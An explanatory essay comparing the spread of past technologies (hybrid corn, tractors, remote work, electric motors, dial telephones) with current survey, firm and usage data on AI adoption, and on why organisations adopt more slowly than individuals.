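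Many farmers outside Iowa had no suitable hybrid corn to plant. A hybrid bred for one length of growing season does badly in another, so breeders had to develop new varieties for each region. Griliches described hybrid corn as a method of inventing, not a single invention. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. Good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the places where farmers planted the most corn, because they expected to earn the most there.

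Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to adoption in each state and district and compared when the curves began, how steeply they rose and where they levelled off. The start depended largely on when suitable seed became available, and the steepness on how much farmers stood to gain. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more almost everywhere, but 15 percent more is 7.5 extra bushels on an acre that yields 50 and only 3 on one that yields 20. The ceiling also depended on profit. It was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt but only 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where hybrid seed wasn't profitable on poorer land.

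These local differences make the national curve look slow. Hybrids went from under 1 percent of Iowa's corn acreage to over 99 percent in the ten years after 1933. The whole country took until 1960 to reach 96 percent, partly because farmers in each region had to wait for seed suited to it.

Sutch argues that hybrid seed had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. The sources Griliches cited for the 15 to 20 percent advantage all date from 1940 or later. Sutch attributes much of the early adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company. During the drought of 1936, farmers saw that one hybrid could survive dry weather, and the resulting sales paid for research into better varieties. If Sutch is right, the farmers who waited until the late 1930s were sensible to do so, because the earlier seed wasn't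 good enough yet.

### Tractors: waiting for a better machine

The tractor is a clearer case of sensible waiting. In 1940, about three decades after manufacturers began selling tractors in quantity, fewer than a quarter of American farms had one. Historians and economists have looked for obstacles to adoption, such as ignorance, small farms and a lack of credit. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) asked whether tractors could have spread this slowly without any such obstacles.

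"Frictionless Technology Diffusion: The Case of Tractors" models American farming from 1910 to 1960, assuming that every farmer knows about tractors, can switch freely, and chooses whatever combination of machines, horses and labour costs least. Adoption in the model is still slow, partly because early tractors were poor and took decades to improve. Farm wages also stayed low until the 1940s, which made it cheap to keep using horses, even though they need far more human labour than tractors do.

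Farmers have more reason to replace horses with tractors when wages rise or tractors improve. Suppose a tractor costs $300 a year more than a team of horses but saves 100 days of work. At a wage of $2 a day, a farmer who buys it loses $100 a year. At $4 a day, the farmer gains $100. If the wage stays at $2 but a better tractor saves 160 days, the farmer gains $20.

Different mechanisms can generate similar curves, so the model's success doesn't prove that ignorance and tight credit were unimportant. But it suggests that low use of a new technology may only mean its advantages are still small for most people, although it is often taken as a sign that they are failing to act on those advantages. Where the advantages are still small, adoption can speed up as soon as the product improves or the alternative becomes more expensive.

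The international record is much less useful here. Fink and colleagues give an average lag of 65 years for tractors, but their estimate for about half of the 86 countries is 69 years, which would mean that tractors reached all of those countries in 1961. Half of their fertiliser estimates also imply arrival in 1961. The United Nations' series of farm statistics begin in 1961, and the equation can't date an arrival later than the first year of data. The 65-year average therefore probably reflects when the records start more than when farmers got tractors.

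### Spring 2020: change within weeks

Remote work and telehealth (medical appointments by video or telephone) had been possible for years before Covid, but few people worked remotely or used telehealth. Both then grew almost as fast as the epidemic.

Americans worked from home on about 7 percent of paid workdays in 2019, around 60 percent in May 2020 and 28 percent in mid-2023, according to *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023). Official estimates show the same pattern at lower levels because they are based on narrower questions. In the Census Bureau's yearly survey, 5.7 percent of workers mainly worked from home in 2019, 17.9 percent in 2021 and 13.8 percent in 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 35 percent of employed people had worked remotely because of the pandemic at some point in the four weeks before its May 2020 survey.

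Telehealth rose even faster from a lower base. Under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, it grew from 0.1 percent of primary care visits in February 2020 to 43.5 percent in April, the US health department reported that July. It also fell back further. About 47 percent of Medicare patients had at least one telehealth appointment in the second quarter of 2020, and about 13 percent did in the last quarter of 2023.

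The peak figures overstate how many people switched. Millions of waiters, shop assistants and other people who could not work from home lost their jobs that spring, which raised the share of remote work among those still employed. Patients cancelled many in-person appointments, which raised the share held by video. But the later figures are still several times higher than those of 2019, and few technologies have spread so far so quickly.

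Almost nobody had to wait for equipment. Most office workers already had a computer and an internet connection at home, and they knew how to make a video call or could learn in an afternoon. Doctors could consult with patients over an ordinary phone. A hospital that had to install new machines or a factory that had to rearrange its floor could not have moved this quickly.

Stay-at-home orders also meant that people didn't have to persuade one another to work remotely. Before 2020, an employee who worked from home risked missing meetings and seeming less committed, because everyone else was in the office. The orders removed this disadvantage by sending whole companies home at once. In the threshold model, this is like pushing everyone past their threshold on the same day. Many then preferred the new arrangement, which may be why remote work settled at about four times its old level. In an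 earlier survey, Barrero, Bloom and Davis found that working from home had gone better than people expected and had lost much of its stigma.

For telehealth, the government also had to suspend its own rules. Payment had held telehealth back much more than software had. Medicare had generally paid for video appointments only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic for the call. In March 2020 it began paying for appointments with patients at home anywhere in the country, at the same rate as in-person visits. The health department also announced that it would not penalise doctors who used everyday video apps in good faith, even if these broke its privacy rules.

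Above all, carrying on as before had become impossible or dangerous. Normally a firm that delays adopting a new technology can keep running its existing business and let others make the first mistakes. In April 2020, a firm that refused to let its staff work remotely might have had to close. When offices and clinics reopened, this pressure disappeared, and people went back to meeting in person wherever they thought it worked better.

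### Technology that runs on existing devices

Most of the long adoption lags in the past were for technologies that needed something new in each place, such as power lines, roads or locally bred seed. A chatbot needs only a phone or computer and an internet connection, so it can reach most countries on the day of its release rather than years later. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70 percent of ChatGPT's traffic at launch but only about 25 percent a month later.

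Part of AI's apparent speed compared with electricity comes from when the count starts. Chatbots rely on computers, phones and the internet, which had already spread widely. Personal computers and mobile phones each took an average of 14 years to reach a country and the internet took 6, and people then spent decades buying devices and learning to use them. A count that starts with the release of ChatGPT leaves out those years, while a count for electric power includes the years spent building power stations and stringing wires.

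Personal computers and the internet reached developing economies quickly, but those economies use them only about half as intensively as advanced economies do. Based on this history, AI is likely to be available almost everywhere within a short time, but there is little reason to expect people everywhere to use it equally or for the same things.

The history of hybrid corn suggests that the speed of adoption also depends on how much a technology has to change to suit each place. A general chatbot can translate a letter in Lagos as easily as in London. But someone has to develop and test a system that reads a particular hospital's records or follows a particular country's tax law, just as someone had to develop seed for a particular growing season. If AI can do most of this adaptation itself, it may remove the kind of delay that held back hybrid corn in the South. No earlier technology could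 do this, so we can't tell from history whether it will.

The shift to remote work in 2020 gives a rough upper limit on how fast a technology can spread when people already have the devices. Within two months, most of the work that people could do on a computer at home had moved there. But the work itself mostly stayed the same. An accountant working from home still prepared the same accounts for the same clients, and the firm did not have to decide which parts of the job to give to a machine or who would be responsible for its mistakes. Changes that require firms to reorganize work have usually taken longer, as they did when factories replaced steam engines with electric motors.

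Finally, the databases leave out inventions that stalled or disappeared. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so that they would have enough data to fit their curves. The average lag of 41 years therefore applies only to technologies that did spread, and can't be used to estimate how likely a new one is to spread.

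## How fast is AI spreading now?

More than a billion people now use AI chatbots, and 62 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Few technologies have gained users so quickly. Yet American workers use generative AI in only about 6 percent of their working hours, and at the recent pace that share would take almost three years to double.

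### Counting users

OpenAI's ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It had 900 million a year later and 1.2 billion, about one in seven people, by the end of September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The number of users tripled in 19 months, doubling about once a year. Growth may have slowed since then, as OpenAI was still reporting "more than 1.2 billion" in early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a news brief that cites Bloomberg. More than 100 million of these users pay, up from roughly 60 million personal and business subscribers in February.

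OpenAI aimed for ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it was still approaching that number about seven months later, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

Google's Gemini app passed a billion users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). It grew only about 5 percent in the last three months of that period. Google counts everyone who uses the app at least once a month, a looser standard than OpenAI's weekly count, and doesn't give a figure for daily use in its financial results. Adding the Gemini and ChatGPT totals would overstate the number of users, because many people use both. Each total may also count some people twice. OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that people with several accounts or devices create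 duplicates, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

Charts of these numbers usually count from each product's launch. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* does this, and puts Facebook's time to a billion users at eight and a half years. (AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives six years, which is too short, since Facebook launched in 2004 and announced its billionth user in 2012.) But when Facebook launched, far fewer people were online than when ChatGPT did, and hardly anyone had a smartphone.

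Kapoor and Narayanan, who objected to a similar chart of ChatGPT's first two months, also pointed out in AI as Normal Technology that the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads at first grew at least as fast as ChatGPT. Threads could recruit users from Instagram, and they considered it "something of a dud" despite its fast start. A fast launch is therefore poor evidence of how far a product will eventually spread. Kapoor and Narayanan were more impressed that Instagram gained a million users in two and a half months in 2010, when it ran only on iPhones and was of little use to anyone whose friends hadn't joined.

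They were right about the chart, but ChatGPT's user count has since kept doubling about once a year, and curiosity can explain two months of growth much more easily than almost four years of it.

### Personal computers, the internet and AI

Personal computers and the internet are more useful comparisons for AI than Facebook because they are also general-purpose technologies. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming designed their survey questions about generative AI to match those a US government survey asked about computers and the internet between 1984 and 2003. Citing this research, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the internet took around five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. They add that personal computers reached early adopters in 1981 but took another 20 years to reach most American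 homes.

Computers spread slowly in part because they were expensive. AI has probably spread faster than either computers or the internet, but the size of its lead also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Appel and colleagues count from 1981 for computers, but Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, date the first mass-market machines to 1977. For generative AI, the usual starting point is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to an earlier language model, would remove most of AI's lead over the internet, although the internet could also be dated earlier.

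### Differences between countries

In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

Appel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured the gap using a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 1 percent of the working-age population and 2 percent of the use would score 2. In August 2025, Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria.

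Claude conversations are an imperfect guide to AI use in general, because Claude is especially popular with programmers and people in poorer countries may prefer whichever chatbot offers the most for free. But the conversations suggest that AI use is narrower in poorer countries. More than half of Claude use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, so much of India's use may come from its software industry. Chatbots reached poorer countries much faster than computers and the internet did, but people there still use them far less than people in rich countries do.

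AI adoption also varies among rich countries. In surveys of workers and firms from 2025 and 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) found large differences between the United States and Europe, and within Europe. An important part of these differences comes from the kinds of workers and firms each country has.

### How much of the working week

User counts give the same weight to someone who asks AI for one recipe a month as to a programmer who works with it all day. The best US data on depth of use come from the Real-Time Population Survey, to which Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions about generative AI in August 2024. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes the result as the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use at work and elsewhere.

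Each quarter about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 fill in the survey online for around two dollars. They belong to a commercial panel whose members signed up over the internet, so they may be more at ease with technology than other Americans. Bick, Blandin and Deming try to correct for this by choosing and weighting respondents to match the population in age, education, income and other characteristics. The survey agrees closely with government surveys on characteristics that weren't used to choose respondents, such as earnings and working from home. Its estimate of ChatGPT use also agrees with a survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. This agreement makes a large bias less likely, but it can't rule out a small one.

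*Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of working hours that AI assisted rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share of hours that respondents thought it had saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

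Dividing the hours by the number of users gives a rough idea of how much each one uses AI. If users work as many hours as everyone else, AI assisted about 5.8 hours of a user's 40-hour week at the start and 6.4 hours at the end. It saved each user about two and a quarter hours a week at both dates. These figures suggest that most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the average time users spent on AI at work had been flat since November 2024. The FRED Blog, however, concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. New users may be holding the average down, since people who have just started presumably use AI less than experienced users do.

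### Widespread but shallow

Since August 2025, Bick and colleagues have also asked workers which tasks they use AI for. There are thousands of possible tasks, so they first ask for each worker's occupation, then show the ten tasks that a government database ranks as most important in that occupation. Respondents tick the tasks they do, and AI users then tick those for which they regularly use generative AI. The results cover almost 14,000 workers in four rounds of the survey, the last in May 2026.

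Bick and colleagues describe workers' adoption of generative AI as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use it, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only about one occupation in six. Two out of five tasks have adoption rates above 20 percent, and the highest rate is 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. No respondents used generative AI to drive trucks or take samples from patients.

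Adoption varies widely between occupations. About 87 percent of computer and information research scientists and 80 percent of chief executives use generative AI at work, but only 14 percent of cleaners and 5 percent of animal caretakers do. The rate for receptionists, under 8 percent, is more surprising because much of their work is handling information. Bick and colleagues compared adoption with several task exposure scores, which are researchers' estimates of how far AI could do or assist each task. The scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation between occupations, depending on which was used. Office and administrative workers use AI less than the scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that some lack technical skills and others face rules about private data.

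Even people in the same job differ. In 40 percent of occupations, between a fifth and half of workers use generative AI, so two accountants at neighbouring desks may do the same work with very different tools. To show what this means for productivity, Bick and colleagues set out a simple model in which the gain to the whole economy is the sum, over all tasks, of

(task's share of all work) × (share of workers who use AI for it) × (gain in productivity when they do)

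Suppose a task makes up 10 percent of all work, 40 percent of the people who do it use AI, and those people become 25 percent more productive at it. Total output then rises by 1 percent. It would rise by 2.5 percent if everyone who does the task used AI, even if the AI did not improve.

Use may deepen as people gain experience. Workers who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, and those whose jobs include a task that suits AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues think people may put effort into learning AI for one obvious purpose and then find it easy to try for others. This is plausible, but experienced users may also have started early because they were already keener on AI.

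All these figures leave out AI that people don't notice they are using. An email program that suggests the end of a sentence may use generative AI, but few people would think to mention it in a survey. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their adoption estimates as a lower bound.

### What firms report

Firms report less AI use than workers do. In a supplement to a US Census Bureau survey, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms reported using AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The share of workers is higher because large firms adopt AI more often and most firms are very small. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50 and 60 percent used AI.

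About 57 percent of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer functions, most commonly sales and marketing. The survey also found that workers used AI in their own tasks in 23 percent of firms. Most of those firms used it for no more than three kinds of task, chiefly writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Some firms had adopted AI for a function but had no workers using it in their own tasks, and others did the reverse.

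In the supplement, firms expected the share of adopters to rise to 22 percent within six months. The share is now about a quarter, according to the latest Census Bureau figures, reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). If the questions are comparable, firms have adopted AI about as fast as they expected, or slightly faster.

The polling company Gallup found that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work in 2025, double the share in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, the share was 53 percent, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). The 53 percent includes anyone who used AI at work at least a few times a year. Only 16 percent of employees used it every day.

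The answer to how many Americans use AI therefore depends heavily on the question:

| What is being measured | Latest figure | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all | 62% | Real-Time Population Survey |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | Real-Time Population Survey |
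| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | Real-Time Population Survey |
| Firms that use AI | about 25% | Census Bureau |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% | Gallup |
| Working hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% | Real-Time Population Survey |
| Working hours that generative AI saves | 2.2% | Real-Time Population Survey |

### When will AI assist half of all work?

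If the share of American working hours assisted by AI keeps growing at its 2024–2026 rate, it will double about every 2.8 years. A share can't keep doubling forever, so a logistic curve is more realistic. On such a curve, the ratio of assisted to unassisted hours grows at a constant rate. That ratio rose 57 percent in a year and three quarters, from 4.1:95.9 to 6.3:93.7. At that rate, it would rise about fifteenfold and reach 1:1 in about ten years, so AI would assist half of all American working hours in around 2036.

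That date is very uncertain, because it depends on only two measurements. The same calculation would give almost 15 years if the true shares were 4.4 and 6.0 percent, and eight years if they were 3.8 and 6.6 percent. The time between the measurements is also unclear, because Bick and colleagues changed their questions about time use after August 2024 and don't compare answers from that month with later ones. If the 4.1 percent figure comes from November rather than August, the doubling time falls to 2.4 years and AI reaches half of all hours in about nine years.

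A more serious problem is that most of the growth so far has come from new users, and that source will run out. If every American worker used AI as much as today's users do, it would assist only about 16 percent of working hours. To reach half, the average user would then have to use AI for about three times as many hours as now, but that average has barely changed over the period these surveys cover. The logistic curve assumes that increases in hours per user will take over from increases in the number of users without any pause.

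The projection could also be far too slow, because it counts the hours workers spend using AI, not the work AI does. If a programmer spends ten minutes giving instructions to an AI agent that then works alone for four hours, the survey may record ten minutes of AI use, or somewhat more if the programmer checks the result. If a company's AI answers customers' questions overnight, no employee may have any hours to report. If AI took over a job completely, the number of assisted hours would fall, because no workers would be left in that job to report them.

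There is some evidence that this kind of use is common among firms that build AI into their own software. Appel and colleagues compared conversations on Claude's website with requests that customers' programs sent to Claude directly. About half of the website conversations mainly delegated a task to Claude, rather than working on it together or asking for an explanation, compared with 77 percent of the requests from programs. Some of these programs still have a person waiting for the answer, so the 77 percent figure does not measure unattended work, but surveys of workers are likely to miss much of that work.

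### Faster measures

Companies that sell AI record how much computing their customers use, including when no person is present. Google counts tokens, the short pieces of text, usually a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. In the third quarter of 2025, customers' software sent and received 7 billion tokens a minute through direct connections to Google's models. A year later the rate was nearly 32 billion, Rijo reports, which implies a doubling time of about five and a half months.

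Token counts overstate how fast AI is spreading. A model that reasons before answering may use many times more tokens than one that answers immediately, and an agent may read thousands of pages of code to fix a single error. Token use can therefore quadruple even if no more firms adopt AI and none give it new tasks. Google may also have won customers from competitors, which would raise its count without raising overall AI use.

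Revenue is a better measure in one respect, because customers have to think the service is worth paying for. Google Cloud, which sells AI and other computing services to businesses, took in $30.7 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Growth had been 82 percent in the previous quarter (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). AI drove much of this increase, but Google Cloud also sells data storage and office software. Some of its customers are AI companies that rent computers to train new models, so part of its revenue comes from building AI rather than using it.

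Of these trends, AI's capabilities are growing fastest. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this by a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is an estimate of how long a skilled person would take. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold a year (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026).

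| What is growing | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Length of the tasks that AI models can complete | 3.6 months |
| Tokens that customers process through Google's models | 5.5 months |
| Google Cloud's revenue | 12 months |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 12 months |
| Share of US working hours that AI assists | 2.8 years |

A longer time horizon means people could hand over more work to AI, but they may not do so. If AI-assisted hours kept growing at their recent rate, they would rise by only about 28 percent over a year in which time horizons grew tenfold. Hours could also grow more slowly than time horizons because more capable models need less supervision. Someone whose AI can only draft a paragraph has to stay with it, while someone whose AI can complete two days' work may only need to write the instructions and check the result. The second person gets far more done with AI but may spend no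 more time using it. The flat number of hours per user is therefore weak evidence that people are getting no more out of AI than they did in 2024.

The flat savings are harder to explain this way, because respondents who handed over whole days of work should have reported saving much more than two hours a week. Either few respondents had handed over that much work by the spring of 2026, or they did not count the agent's work as time saved. The first is more likely for most occupations, because METR's tasks come largely from software and most Americans do other work.

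## Why do organisations adopt more slowly than individuals?

A person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon and keep whatever time it saves. A firm benefits only if the saved time leads to more output or lower costs, which usually requires changing what other people do too. If AI helps a lawyer draft a contract in an hour instead of a day, the client may get it no sooner, because a partner still takes a week to review it. Economists use the term complementary investment for the training, redesign and equipment that a firm needs before it can benefit from a technology.

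A standard example of slow adoption by organisations is the electrification of factories. In *Computer and Dynamo*, Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator, to explain why rapid innovation had brought such slow productivity gains.

### Electric motors in old factories

In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another arrangement would have made the work faster. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were running, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

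*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that the first manufacturers to use electricity simply replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. In the 1890s some manufacturers began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that one department could work while another was switched off. A few went further and eliminated the shafts by giving every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive.

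Replacing only the steam engine gained little, because energy made up just 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, so even at the top of both ranges, the saving was less than 1 percent of total costs.

Unit drive let manufacturers arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and install overhead cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many had raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Manufacturers with good results were probably keener to report them, so the average gain may have been smaller. But even a 5 percent gain would have been worth several times the saving on coal.

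| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity that drove factory machines |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compare this history with growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the capital and labour that produce it. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, even as electric motors took over half the work of driving machines. It then grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

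Many manufacturers had good reason to wait. Their old factories still worked, and the best layout for unit drive needed a different building, ideally single-storey. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Adding a few motors to an old plant was cheaper but brought few of the benefits. In the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good, firms built new plants around electric power.

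The surge had causes other than reorganisation. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper from about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher in real terms than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to use labour better. David and Wright give the change in the labour market as much attention as electrification. The four decades factories took to electrify are therefore a poor basis for forecasting AI adoption, especially since a firm seldom has to abandon a building to use AI. But electrification does show that a technology can become common long before it raises productivity much, if firms fit it into their old way of working.

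### Replacing telephone operators

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, took even longer to automate a single task. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose to study AT&T partly because the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply to it. The company had money and capable engineers, and it made its own equipment.

In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service reached 32 percent of its network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. AT&T's last manual exchange, on an island off California, switched to dial in 1978.

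For much of the first thirty years, the machine wasn't good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service than operators. By 1917 the company's engineers thought machines could match operators for speed and accuracy and would cut the number of operators a city needed by 70 to 80 percent.

But besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote out the tickets for billing, and helped callers who didn't know a number or couldn't get through. AT&T had to find other ways to do this. It also had to supply telephones with dials, print new directories and teach the public to dial. Callers in large cities had been asking for an exchange by name, which a machine could not process, so AT&T put letters next to the digits on the dial and had people dial the start of the name.

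Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm may be right not to automate just one task. Suppose automating a telephone switchboard saves 10 cents a call but creates 15 cents of extra work, because billing is still designed around operators. The firm then loses 5 cents a call. If it automates billing too and saves another 10 cents, the extra work disappears and the firm gains 20 cents a call. But it has to pay for the whole change up front, so it needs enough calls to recover the cost. A trial that automates only one task can therefore fail even when a complete change would be profitable.

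Once AT&T had worked out how to make the change, the size of each local market largely determined when that market switched. The number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers can form about a billion pairs, so operators' work became much harder as a city grew. Small towns did not have this problem, and machines were not worth their cost there until the equipment improved or the town grew. The long wait after 1940 was probably due more to costs in small towns than to the difficulty of reorganising.

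AT&T was also a regulated monopoly with little to fear from competitors. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation, if anything, encouraged the company to buy machines, because it could use the expense to justify higher prices. Even so, a company that risked losing its customers might have adopted them faster.

Some technologies need hardly any reorganisation. Doctors could prescribe antibiotics without changing how they practised, and antibiotics spread quickly. Some uses of AI are similar. For example, a bank can replace the program that checks card payments for fraud and leave everything else as it was. Such uses should spread much faster than those that change who does what.

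### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money before it brings any in, and official statistics record most of that cost but little of what it buys. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that this can make a useful technology look harmful at first. Statisticians calculate productivity growth roughly as

output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

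A machine counts as output in the year a firm builds it and as capital in the years it is in use, but a new procedure or a trained workforce usually counts as neither.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI in the first year and five in the second. The new procedures are worth what they cost to develop, and from the third year they add 20 percent of that value to annual output.

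| Year | Workers on redesign | Goods produced | Measured productivity compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.0 million | – |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0 million | −10% |
| 2 | 5 | $9.7 million | −3% |
| 3 | 0 | $10.3 million | +3% |

Plotted as a graph, the last column looks like a J. But productivity doesn't change if the procedures are counted too. In year 1 the firm made $9 million worth of goods and $1 million worth of procedures, so it produced as much as before. In year 3 the extra $0.3 million is the return on the $1.5 million it had invested in procedures. The statistics understate productivity at first because they don't count the procedures as an output, and overstate it later because they don't count them as an input.

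Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate this hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, part of the difference may be the value of its procedures and skills. In the published version of their paper, they calculate that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. In the working paper, they found only a small but growing effect for AI. The method assumes that share prices are right, so if excitement about AI pushes them too high, it will count the excess as investment.

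### Which firms adopt AI?

If reorganising is the hard part, well-managed firms should find AI easier to adopt. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,292 British firms. In a 2020 government survey, managers had described how they solved problems, tracked performance, set targets and treated staff, and their answers gave each firm a management score from 0 to 1. The next survey recorded which technologies each firm had used in 2023. Management was measured three years earlier, so AI is unlikely to have improved the scores.

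Better-managed firms were more likely to use AI, even compared with firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity. Firms with a management score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference) were about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI, based on the coefficients Coyle and colleagues report. About a third of firms in the sample used it. Of the management practices, tracking performance mattered most. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were also more likely to use AI, perhaps because people close to the work can see where it would help.

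Coyle and colleagues found no such link for robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and they take this as a sign that AI makes unusual demands on management. The comparison with software is weak, because about 93 percent of the firms that could use specialised software already did, which left few non-users to compare them with. The comparison with robots is better, because about 40 percent of the firms that could use robots did, a share much closer to AI's.

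The study also leaves out the half of respondents that said AI did not apply to their business. Some of these firms may have been wrong, and failing to see a use for AI could result from poor management. Management also explains little of the variation in AI use. AI users had an average management score of 0.61, compared with 0.59 for non-users.

Many firms have since adopted AI tools that need little management. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais surveyed nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms early in 2026 for *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (2026). More than half used AI, up from about a third in 2025, but most relied on general tools such as ChatGPT. Only about one in ten had a system tailored to its own operations.

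Economists similarly told Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, in November 2026 that firms rather than the technology set the pace of AI adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). They described use as "wide but shallow". They also warned that white-collar workers might face something like the "China shock", when many American factory workers lost their jobs to competition from Chinese imports. So they evidently did not think that slow adoption would make the effects small.

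Executives describe some of the obstacles in *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), an Axios article from the same month. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved. Brian Elliott, who works at a workplace consulting firm, said that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. Some banks are holding back because they might be liable if an AI agent bought something that a customer didn't want. Consultants have an incentive to emphasise such obstacles, because they profit from telling firms that they need to transform themselves. But Anthropic, which would rather sell AI without delay, also lists resistance to change within organisations as an obstacle to its growth.

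### What has AI done for firms' productivity?

The most detailed evidence of a J-curve inside firms comes from American factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records of each plant's performance. This was before ChatGPT, when AI in a factory usually meant systems that make predictions or decisions from data, such as cameras that spot defects.

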